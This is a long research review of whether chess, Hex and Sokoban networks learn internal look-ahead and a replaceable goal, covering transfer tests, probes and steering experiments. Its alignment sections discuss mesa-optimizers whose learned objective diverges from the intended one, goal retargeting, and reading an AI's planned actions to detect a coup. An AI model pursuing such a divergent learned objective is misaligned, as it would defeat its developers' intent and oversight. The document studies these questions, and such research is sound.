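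A network's success on familiar cases reveals little about whether it looks ahead or recognizes familiar patterns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes networks that can learn two methods for sorting a list, only one of which still works on lists longer than those in training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the paths of orbiting bodies and then adapted them to new physics tasks. The networks predicted orbits well, but they did not apply Newton's laws to the new tasks and behaved as if they had learned rules specific to the original task. In chess, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network trained to imitate good moves reliably follows the rules in positions very unlike its training data, but adapts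 its strategy only partly when the game itself changes.

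## Does the skill survive a change in the rules of chess?

A network that learned chess by imitating Stockfish kept most of its skill when only the positions changed, but much less when the way to win changed. It solved puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces almost as well as ordinary ones. It lost strength in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and did badly in Horde, where one side has no king. This network is not Leela, and apparently nobody has tested whether Leela's look-ahead works in a variant.

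If Leela works out later moves by a general procedure, it should play almost as well from an unfamiliar arrangement of pieces, because a rook on h4 attacks along the same lines however the game began. If it relies on stored combinations, it should play worse the less a position resembles its training games.

Changing the winning condition does less to distinguish between the accounts. The network's input describes the board but not the aim of the game, so even a perfect internal search would still look for the old kind of win. A better test for this kind of change is how quickly the network can relearn.

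Some loss of strength is also compatible with real search, because a search that stops before the end of the game has to evaluate the positions it reaches. For example, Pleiss and colleagues ran Leela's full program on their three sets of positions with two seconds of search per move. Its average loss per move rose from 3.9 centipawns in well-known openings to 53.7 with randomly placed pieces. Part of that increase must come from the positions themselves, since mistakes lose more when many pieces are undefended.

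### Extra queens and crowded boards

The most thorough test is in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár. They removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions in ChessBench, then trained a 270-million-parameter policy to predict Stockfish's top move in the rest. In the removed positions, a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Only promoting a pawn can produce such positions in ordinary chess.

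The network chooses from 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one. (Leela's program discards illegal moves, so this part of the test would not work on Leela.) The test sets contain about 1,000 positions each:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Move in Stockfish's top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
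| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Games, extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Games, same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

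The network has learned how the pieces move, even in unfamiliar positions. It made only four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, and in all four it moved a pinned piece, exposing its own king. One of these was a queen move that would otherwise have been checkmate. There was a pinned piece on the board in 342 puzzles, so the network usually avoided this mistake.

The puzzles are also the best test of skill, because only one move keeps the player's advantage. The network found the complete solution to 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the gap of about four percentage points could be due to chance, although the unfamiliar puzzles were slightly shorter on average and so may have been easier.

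That is roughly what we would expect if the network had learned a general procedure, but the change is mild. A third queen moves exactly like the first, and a fork by a promoted queen is still a queen fork. The flexible patterns that p.b. proposed would also carry over, because they use general circuits for what each piece attacks. Mészáros and colleagues removed unusual sets of pieces from the training data, but they did not remove any kind of combination.

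Agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of skill in game positions with extra pieces, where the fall from 56.3% to 30.5% looks much worse. A player with three queens can often win in dozens of ways, and Stockfish's first choice is only one. Mészáros and colleagues argue instead that these late positions offer fewer good moves, which should make agreement easier. The figures can't settle this, because a slightly slower win and a terrible blunder both count as the same error. Measuring how much each move worsens the player's position, as Pleiss and colleagues did, would help.

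Starting positions have a different problem, because landing in the top ten is easy. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and Stockfish and the network both rarely move a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12 serious candidates. In 72% of the 959 Chess960 positions, the network advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares. Stockfish chose one of those moves in 28%, and its choice varied much more with the arrangement of the pieces. The network seems to have carried over an opening habit from ordinary chess.

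On the crowded boards, White has a king, two to four rooks and three to 15 knights against a lone king. A typical board has perhaps 70 legal moves, so a random choice would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and fall in its top ten about 14% of the time. The network did only slightly better. It had learned how the pieces move but showed almost no sign of having learned which moves are good. Here too, many of the moves that Stockfish ranked lower may have been winning.

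### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements, and the aim is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white pawn.

Mészáros and colleagues ran a tournament for each set of rules between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games between each pair of players. For Horde they used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. They also had the network play on Lichess.

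| Game | Legal moves | Place among six | Share of points | Lichess rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 61% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 15% | 1178 |

At the rates in the first column, a player who makes 40 moves in a game would try at least one illegal move in about 3% of ordinary games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games.

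The network was about 105 Elo above the average of its five opponents in ordinary chess and about 132 below it in Chess960, a substantial drop of nearly 240 points. Its opening habit can't explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the opening moves of the Chess960 tournament games before the network took over. The network seems to have played worse in the unfamiliar middlegames that followed.

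Judging by its Lichess ratings, the network loses almost no strength in Chess960. It rated above 48.5% of players in ordinary bullet chess (very fast games) and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people lose strength in Chess960 as well, because they also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This is plausible, but the network's Chess960 rating is hard to trust. Lichess rates the two games separately, and people made up 57% of the network's opponents in Chess960 but only 14% in ordinary bullet. The network also scored 30% in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041. If they had all been close to that average, the score would imply a rating of about 1890, well above its actual 1571. The opponents probably varied widely in strength, which makes the rating less reliable.

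In Horde, Mészáros and colleagues report that the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. They conclude that it played better as Black, with a new goal, than as White, with 36 pawns and the usual goal. But their table of results implies that it won 45 games as Black, and that 76 is the total for both colours. That still leaves a win rate of 18% as Black against 12% as White, probably because Horde favours Black. When the Fairy-Stockfish versions played each other, Black won 61% of the games.

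Horde also changes Black's goal only mildly. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so a network that still favoured captures would make some progress towards the new goal without adapting at all.

### A new rule changes what the pieces are worth

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* gives an idea of how much a chess network would have to relearn. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine altered versions of chess, such as chess without castling or with pawns that can also step sideways. They did not test whether a network trained on one version could play another, but they did compare the openings that the networks preferred. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

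D = average of [log p(s) − log q(s)]

Here *s* is an opening drawn from the variant network's policy, p(s) is the probability this network gives the whole opening, and q(s) is the probability the ordinary chess network gives it. A value of zero means that the two networks give openings the same probabilities.

For openings of 20 moves, the divergence is 2.5 when stalemate counts as a win, 13.2 without castling, and 20.3 when pawns can never move two squares. Dividing by 20 gives the typical disagreement per move. Without castling, this is 0.66, and e^0.66 is about 1.9, so the ordinary network gives a typical move about half the probability that the specialist does. When stalemate counts as a win, the two networks' probabilities differ by only 13% per move, as expected, since stalemates happen at the end of the game.

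The value of the pieces changes too. Tomašev and colleagues estimated these values by predicting the results of AlphaZero's games from the number of pieces each side had. In ordinary chess, a knight is worth 3.05 pawns and a queen 9.5. When pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.9. Giving up a knight for two pawns is normally a bad trade, but under this rule it is reasonable. A network could therefore calculate every line correctly and still choose a bad move, because it would judge the final position by the old values. So poor play after a rule change does not show which part of the network failed.

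### Moving a network from one game to another

AlphaZero uses the same design for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game has its own trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Reusing a network across these games is also difficult in practice because the boards differ in size and the inputs describe different pieces.

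Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, found a way around this. They used convolutional networks that can run on a board of any size, and a system called Ludii that describes hundreds of games in a common format. This let them reuse the trained parameters for an input such as "player 1 has a piece here" when they moved a network from one game to another. They trained each network for 20 hours, moved it to a new game, and had it play 300 games against a network trained on the new game for 20 hours. Then they trained the transferred network on the new game for another 20 hours and repeated the match.

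Many of the tests used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. In *misère* Hex, the player who completes a chain loses.

| Trained on | Moved to | Wins without retraining | Wins after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98.3% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45.3% |
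| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Minishogi (5×5 board) | Shogi (9×9 board) | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36.0% |

The successes on larger boards are partly due to weak opponents. Games on a large board take longer, so an opponent trained there completes fewer rounds of training in 20 hours. Networks transferred to smaller boards won less than half their games in most cases, and networks transferred to a different game usually won almost none.

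The zeros for misère Hex are striking because both players used MCTS, with 800 rounds of search per move. The search program applied the new rules and scored finished games correctly, but the network guiding it still rated positions higher when they were good for making a connection. This is like using a strong chess network to guide a program whose goal is to get checkmated. The result gives little evidence about whether the network itself searches, since it had no information about the new goal.

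Retraining is more informative. After 20 hours of retraining on misère Hex, the 11×11 network beat the specialist in 98.3% of games, so much of what it had learned was evidently useful for the opposite goal. It still won 93.0% when Soemers and colleagues reset its final layers before retraining, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the body of the network. But it had trained for 40 hours in total, and the specialist for only 20. The useful part could also have been simple knowledge, such as which stones are connected, rather than a procedure for looking ahead. The network from the 19×19 board did worse than one trained from scratch, so earlier training does not always help.

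In a follow-up, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (2023), Soemers and colleagues extended the method to a system with more than 1,000 games and again found some transfers that worked very well without retraining. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) instead describes a single transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex together. One network can evidently handle several sets of rules, but this one was trained on all of them, so its success doesn't show how it would handle new rules.

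### The help-mate proposal

In the discussion of composed chess problems, p.b. proposed a similar retraining test for Leela, using *help-mates*. In a help-mate, White and Black cooperate to get Black's king checkmated within a set number of moves, but the pieces move as usual and checkmate means the same thing.

Switching to help-mates is a small change for a search procedure. Minimax assumes that Black picks the reply that is worst for White, and a search for help-mates would assume the best one. Everything else, including move generation and checkmate detection, can stay the same. The change is much larger for a network with stored combinations. Sacrifices like the knight move to g6 work because they force the reply, and there is no need to force an opponent who is cooperating. Many of the best moves in a help-mate, such as Black blocking its own king's last escape square with a rook, would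 be absurd in a normal game.

p.b. argued that retraining Leela on help-mates should work much better if it has learned an algorithm for looking ahead than if it relies on a mass of patterns that are useless for the new task. But p.b. also expected the result to be hard to interpret, and Jenner's reply shows why. He expects Leela to learn help-mates faster than a new network would, but mainly because of things closer to pattern recognition than to search. Both explanations therefore predict some head start and differ only on its size and cause. The misère Hex result is ambiguous in the same way.

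A chess network that knows how the pieces move and attack but has little or no look-ahead would be a better comparison than a new network. The weak network that Jenner's team used to filter puzzles might work, if researchers could account for its much smaller size. They could also check whether the retrained Leela still uses head L12H12 to link later moves to earlier ones, or remove that head before retraining and see whether learning slows down. No one appears to have published any version of this experiment.

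### Nobody has looked for Leela's look-ahead in a variant

Nearly all the evidence above concerns how well networks play, and most of it comes from networks other than Leela. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained is much weaker than Leela, playing roughly as well as Stockfish at level 3 out of 20. Nobody has shown that it looks ahead even in ordinary chess, so its difficulties in Chess960 may be weak evidence about a network that does.

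The experiments that identified Leela's look-ahead, and the later ones by Cruz and Sandmann and colleagues, all used ordinary chess. No published study seems to have tested L12H12, or any other head involved in look-ahead, in Chess960 or another variant.

The closest work is *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues. They collected 240 Chess960 positions that illustrate six strategic concepts and applied probes to the 270M ChessBench network. Probes trained on ordinary positions recognised knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) with 83.6% accuracy in ordinary chess and 72.4% in Chess960. For control of the centre, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.9%.

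Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the fault may lie with the probe, which could have learned to use signs that accompany outposts only in ordinary games. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better, at 72.5%, but they had only 40 positions per concept. They also put the network's Chess960 play closer to amateur level, but report no games. An outpost is a feature of the current position, so these results don't bear on look-ahead.

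Leela would be a convenient subject for a proper test. Its program has accepted Chess960 positions since Lc0 (2019) added support for them, at first without any code for training on the variant. Almost a year later, Birchfield (2020) wrote in a forum post, *Chess engines that are tuned/trained to chess960*, that Leela's training still used no Chess960 games. A month after that post, Leela reached the final of a Chess960 tournament for engines, where it drew 42 games against Stockfish and lost eight. Leela used its search in those games, so a single pass through the network remains untested. Researchers would also have to check whether T82's later training data included Chess960 games.

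The experiment would need few new tools. Researchers could use Stockfish to find puzzles in Chess960 games, then patch the 3rd move's target square, cut the link in L12H12, and apply the probe already trained on ordinary puzzles. Since many Chess960 games come to resemble ordinary ones after the opening, the positions with randomly placed pieces from Pleiss and colleagues would be a harder test. Jenner's team kept only puzzles that Leela solved. In a variant, that filter would select the positions where Leela's old patterns still work. Researchers would therefore also have to keep the puzzles Leela fails, and report how often it fails and whether the link to the later move is still active when it does.

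## Does Leela hold a goal that could be replaced?

Leela probably doesn't hold a goal that could be replaced, though nobody has tested this directly. Its network uses later moves to choose the present one, but it could do this without storing "win the game" as a separate item that a researcher could swap for another goal. Every game in its training had the same aim, so training did not favor keeping that aim separate from knowledge of chess. However, some of the indirect evidence suggests that Leela does hold a replaceable goal.

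### Why alignment researchers ask about goals

The question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how a system works, not what it achieves, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a chess network might play winning moves because training selected for them, without itself searching for a win.

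When a trained network is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Training usually depends only on the network's behaviour, so the mesa-objective may differ from the one the developers intended. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. An agent that followed rules of thumb instead of optimizing would be more likely to get lost.

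In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) hopes to use the same structure. He proposes finding the AI's internal concept of what its developers want, such as "what the user intends", then finding its internal search process and making that concept the search's target. The developers would still have to choose the right target, but the system could no longer be searching for something else. The proposal requires a search that accepts different goals. *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth's follow-up post, gives the example of a path-finding algorithm, which works for any start and end point.

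Look-ahead alone does not give Leela a goal that could be replaced. In the running example, Leela might represent the rook's move to h4 and raise the probability of the knight sacrifice because the two moves tend to work together. The network would not have to represent checkmate as the aim. Even a network that compared several lines could have its aim built into every step of the comparison. Jenner likewise thinks Leela could search even if no part of it explicitly represented the objective of winning.

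### The full program has a goal, but replacing it is not enough

The complete Leela program does have a goal that a programmer can find. Its tree search scores finished games by the rules and other positions by the network's value output. Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of hand-written search as an optimizer. A programmer could swap wins and losses in both kinds of score with little code, and the program would then search for ways to lose.

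Leela would probably be bad at trying to lose. Its policy would still direct the search towards moves that win. Its value output would also be misleading, because it estimates the result when both players are trying to win. A lone king against a king and queen is almost certain to lose in ordinary chess, but it cannot force an opponent who is avoiding checkmate to deliver it. Soemers and colleagues saw the same failure when they transferred networks from Hex to misère Hex.

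A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar objection using Stockfish. If Stockfish's goal were to have as many pawns as possible, its rules for judging who is likely to win would no longer help, and neither would its table of solved endgames. The search could still run with the new goal, but it would lose most of what makes it fast.

Wentworth answered a related objection by arguing that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the target is a useful guide wherever the target is. The equivalent in chess would be knowing which squares a piece can reach, and Leela has many attention heads that follow piece moves. That knowledge would be as useful for losing a queen as for winning one. How well a network would perform with a new goal therefore depends on how much of its knowledge is independent of the goal, as well as on whether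 the goal is separate.

### Reasons to doubt that the network has a separate goal

The policy's training never tells it what the search was trying to achieve. Suppose the search gives 80% of its visits to a knight sacrifice and 20% to a queen retreat. Training then reduces

−0.8 · log p(sacrifice) − 0.2 · log p(retreat)

which is lowest when the policy gives the moves 80% and 20%. The formula would be the same if the search had been looking for the fastest way to lose. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, the policy's training objective is to predict a search, not to win. Representing the aim of winning might help with that prediction, but so would knowing which kinds of sacrifice tend to attract visits.

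A separate goal would also take a lot of computation to use. A network that stored only "give checkmate" would have to work out in each position why a sheltered king or an extra rook helps, and Leela has just 15 layers for the whole calculation. Training can save that work by building the value of these features into the network. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that training may favour such substitutes for the real objective because they save computation. Another commenter on Wentworth's post asked why training wouldn't fill a search with shortcuts for one goal if the search only ever served that goal.

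Leela's structure also follows the geometry of chess. It keeps a list of numbers for each square, its input describes how pieces move, and many of its attention heads specialise in one type of piece. This makes it unlikely that the same parts could plan anything other than chess moves. The structure is weaker evidence against a replaceable goal *within* chess, since planning to lose the queen would require the same geometry.

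The forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues provide some behavioural evidence that the policy does not reliably choose moves by where they lead. In nearly all of them, the policy passes over a move even though the value output rates the resulting position higher. In the puzzle where a winning rook sacrifice ends at 12.1%, for example, the value output gives a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.8% after the rook check that the policy ranks higher.

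But the value output evaluated those positions in separate runs, and a network with an explicit goal would make the same mistake if its search missed the winning line. This explanation is less convincing for short lines. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which are only three moves long counting the opponent's reply. The evidence for Leela's look-ahead is strongest in that range.

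Jenner thinks it "quite unlikely" that Leela contains retargetable search. Even before the project began, he did not expect to find a compact representation of the objective, which is one reason he was never very excited about using Leela as a small-scale model of learned search for safety research. His view is an informed guess, because his team did not look for such a representation.

### Reasons to think it might

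Hubinger and colleagues expected chess to be a task that favours internal search. They thought that a network playing well without an outside search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, assuming realistic limits on computation. They illustrate the argument with a simple model. Training has a total amount of effort *P* to spend on *N* different situations, each of which needs its own solution. Giving the network the ability to do an amount *x* of searching for itself costs f(x). The effort available for each situation is then

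(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a search ability of 10 uses 500 of it. With 10 situations, ready-made solutions get 1,000/10 = 100 units each, compared with 500/10 + 10 = 60 if the network also learns to search. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 without search and 10.5 with it, so searching is much better.

Chess has vastly more positions than that, but they don't each need a separate solution, because the same fork or sacrifice works in many of them. Hubinger and colleagues add that hand-written tree search may reduce the benefit of learning to search internally. Leela's outside search makes up for a weak policy when the full program plays, but it also makes internal search more useful, because training rewards the policy for predicting what the outside search will find.

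Replaceable goals are also useful in search when the final goal never changes. *What's General-Purpose Search* describes finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding one to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same method for each part. A chess network might similarly work on "draw the pawn off the h-file" as a step towards checkmate. If one procedure handled many such steps, it would need to represent which one it was working on.

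Cruz found that the head L12H12 helps link the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves to earlier ones, as we might expect from a reusable procedure. But a head can pass on information about a later move without representing what the move is for. L12H12 is also more active in lines that end in checkmate, so it may be partly tied to that kind of result.

The value output is another reason not to dismiss the idea. It shares the body of the network with the policy, so the body has to supply the information that a small output network uses to estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss. A third output, which Sandmann and colleagues describe, predicts how many moves remain in the game. Leela therefore represents a lot about how a game is likely to end. An estimate of the result would be a goal only if the network chose moves because they improved that estimate. The experiments show that later moves affect both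 the estimate and the choice of move, but they don't show that the estimate itself affects the choice.

No study of Leela's look-ahead seems to have searched systematically for a goal representation. Jenner says his team's results could not show whether Leela is "trying" to win or pursuing some other objective that usually leads to winning. He is reasonably optimistic that researchers could find out, but only with a lot more work.

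### An explicit goal may matter less for safety

In his post, Jenner argued that the usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to systems with a compact, explicit objective. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if researchers could read the future actions that lead an AI to choose its present one, they might be able to tell whether it was planning a coup, even if it had no explicit representation of its objective. Jenner accepted that explicit objectives might be less crucial for safety than he had suggested.

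He also gave reasons why the method might not work beyond Leela. Chess favours look-ahead unusually strongly, and its moves and positions are clearly defined. His team selected positions where they could use a stronger engine to work out which line the network was probably following. With an AI acting in the world, researchers might not have a single example where they knew the real reason for an action.

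The probe for Leela's 3rd move is a small step towards reading plans, and it works whether or not Leela has a separate goal. Wentworth's proposal to replace the goal fails without one, though he notes that a system without retargetable search might also be less dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues, however, say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

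### Steering changes a preference, not the goal

When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela to play more boldly, they changed only how much weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. The network was still playing ordinary chess to win, so this did not give it a new goal. Reducing the weight on king safety in an old version of Stockfish would have a similar effect, since the engine would take more risks but still play for checkmate.

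The way they chose the push also limits what it can do, because they looked for the change that most affected a concept's score immediately after the next move. A push towards losing the queen, found this way, might make Leela put its queen where a pawn could take it. An opponent who wanted to stop Leela from losing its queen could then choose not to take it. A network that had adopted the new goal would look for a way to leave the opponent no legal move except taking the queen, even if this required a quiet move first.

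### How to test for a replaceable goal

The direct test is to find a candidate goal representation, replace it, and see whether the network plans competently for the new goal. Finding a candidate is hard because a probe learns from differences between positions, and Leela's goal is the same in all of them. Stalemate could provide some variation, since a losing player wants it for the draw and a winning player tries to avoid it. Researchers could compare Leela's internal state in puzzles where the best line forces stalemate with its state in puzzles where the best line forces checkmate. They would have to check that any difference reflected the aim of the line and not just which player was ahead.

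Researchers would also need to test the method on a network known to have a replaceable goal. They could train one on several goals and include the current goal in its input, much as Maia-3 receives the players' ratings. If the method could not find the goal in that network, failing to find one in Leela would be only weak evidence that Leela has none.

Forcing the opponent to take the queen would be a better new goal than Black's goal in Horde, which mostly does not conflict with good chess. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are roughly 810,000 lines of four moves, so an ordinary program could check them all and find puzzles with only one correct first move. The altered Leela should solve these more often than the original network, and more often than copies given a random change of the same size or a push towards giving the queen away at once. Patching the square of the 3rd move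 in the new line should also now affect its choice of first move. If the altered network only made one-move offers of its queen, the researchers would have changed a preference rather than replaced a goal.

Success would be strong evidence for a replaceable goal, but failure would be harder to interpret. The new goal might take effect while Leela's old rules of thumb still discard the right moves too early. Testing positions with very few legal moves would reduce this problem. Researchers could also keep the new goal fixed and briefly retrain the rest of the network. If learning to lose its queen took at least as long as it did for a copy retrained without the replacement, the supposed goal representation probably was not directing Leela's play.

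## Do networks in other domains learn similar planning?

Some networks in other domains do plan, but their methods vary with the task and the network's design. The best-understood example is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It marks routes on an internal map of the board, extends them from both ends and pulls them back from dead ends, using the same weights at each step. A small transformer that finds paths in trees works backwards from its goal, and a Go network seems to use a shortcut to judge one long sequence of moves. The most common feature is that plans are stored by location. Leela stores coming moves on their target squares, and the Sokoban network stores future actions at the places they concern.

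### Plans drawn on the Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board.

Most of this research concerns the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like T82, it keeps a list of numbers for every square, but it is *recurrent*, meaning that it runs the same layers repeatedly and updates a stored state each time. The usual version has three layers and runs them three times before each action. Each run is called a *tick*, and the state carries over from one action to the next. The network learns by trial and error, from rewards for pushing boxes onto targets, without a planning program to guide or teach it.

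Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Each answer is one of four directions or "never". Both answers depend on what the network does later, so a probe that finds them in the network's current activations is reading a prediction. Probes given only the activations for one square did far better than probes given the raw board, and adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores its plan square by square. Drawn as arrows, the probes' answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with an arrow missing or wrong.

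Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read the network's plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 *channels*, which are maps of the board with one number per square. If a "right" channel is strongly active on a square, the plan is to push a box on that square to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the planned routes. Some cover moves up to roughly ten steps ahead and others cover moves ten to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

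To test this reading, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

### How a route grows and how it dies

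Bush and colleagues had watched the decoded routes grow from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights responsible, which work as follows:

1. The network activates path channels on a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. A small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, copies that activity to the next square. If a route leads right across one square, the kernel extends it to the square on the right. A mirror-image kernel works backwards from the target, since a box that enters a target moving right must have come from the left.
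3. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another, so routes turn mainly when they cannot continue straight.
4. Walls produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase the last few squares, until another branch takes over.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one wins.

To test the fourth step, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level in which a route runs into a wall. When they made the negative values beside the wall positive, the network planned a route through it. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also help settle the competition between directions. To test the fifth step, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right"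 channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

This comes close to search, because the network develops alternatives and drops the ones that fail. But it does not choose between working routes by how good they are. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a starting state with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. It kept the longer one, although its training had penalised every extra step. It normally finds short routes because they connect first.

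Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present the network as a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and regard the activity in the path channels as something like a learned estimate of value. Only part of the network's goal appears to be replaceable. The network plans towards the targets wherever they are, so moving them redirects its plans. But the weights that start the routes encode the rule that boxes belong on targets, so giving the boxes another purpose would probably mean changing those weights.

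### Changing the plan changes the play

Bush and colleagues also rewrote plans to see whether the network would follow them. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long way, and another 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to a target. At each chosen square they changed the network's state *g* to

g′ = g + w

where *w* is the list of weights that the probe had learned for one answer. They added "never" along the short way and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long way:

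| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Jenner's team did not show that Leela would choose a first move to prepare for a later move they had inserted. This experiment goes part of the way towards such a result. The researchers supplied the first step of the long route, but the network had to plan and carry out the rest.

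Taufeeque and colleagues could change the network's next action in 53.2% of cases by writing directly to the path channels for the player's movements, compared with 20.7% using an earlier probe for the same movements. They concluded that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The planning also works in some unfamiliar situations. Bush and colleagues show the network planning routes for five or six boxes after training on four, and even in levels with no player on the board. The network found another route when they added a wall across its planned one, but sometimes did not change its plan when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. These are selected examples, but they are the kind of evidence that p.b. asked for in chess, where no comparable demonstration exists.

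### Why extra time helps a recurrent network

A DRC network plays better if it has to wait a few steps before acting. Bush and colleagues found that its plans became more accurate over five idle steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. They then built levels where the extra time should matter. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target looks like a good move but permanently blocks the corridor.

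The network solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long. It needed two idle steps to reach that rate with 10 squares, and three with 14. The decoded plans showed a route growing back from the far end. Once the route reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearer box aside. This is better evidence of step-by-step planning than a falling success rate on longer chess puzzles, because the time needed grows with the distance the plan has to cover.

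Time helps because each tick repeats the same calculation. The kernel that extends a route to the right on the first tick does the same on the fifteenth, starting from wherever the route has reached, so training only had to produce it once. Leela's 15 layers each have their own weights and run once per forward pass. If layer 10 has learned to work out the consequences of a move, layer 13 can do the same for the next move only if training has taught it separately. Leela also cannot use idle time, because a second run on the same position gives the same answer.

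Leela does reuse weights across squares. Its attention head L12H12 applies the same weights to every pair of squares, so it can link several later moves to earlier ones at once. But when each step of a calculation depends on the previous step's result, the steps have to happen in successive layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps Leela can perform.

A network can plan without recurrence. Bush and colleagues trained a Sokoban network with 24 blocks, each with its own weights, and found preliminary signs of similar planning. Its plan for the boxes improved until about the tenth block, and its plan for the player until about the sixteenth. In two of the four levels they illustrate, it had no working plan by the tenth block. This network resembles Leela more closely than the DRC does. The result suggests that training can spread a planning procedure over separate layers, but that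 the network then has to learn similar steps repeatedly.

Repeating a step does not guarantee a large benefit either. Bush and colleagues trained one DRC with one layer and nine ticks, and another with nine layers and one tick. Five idle steps let the one-layer version solve an extra 0.8% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer version, whose state also carries over between actions.

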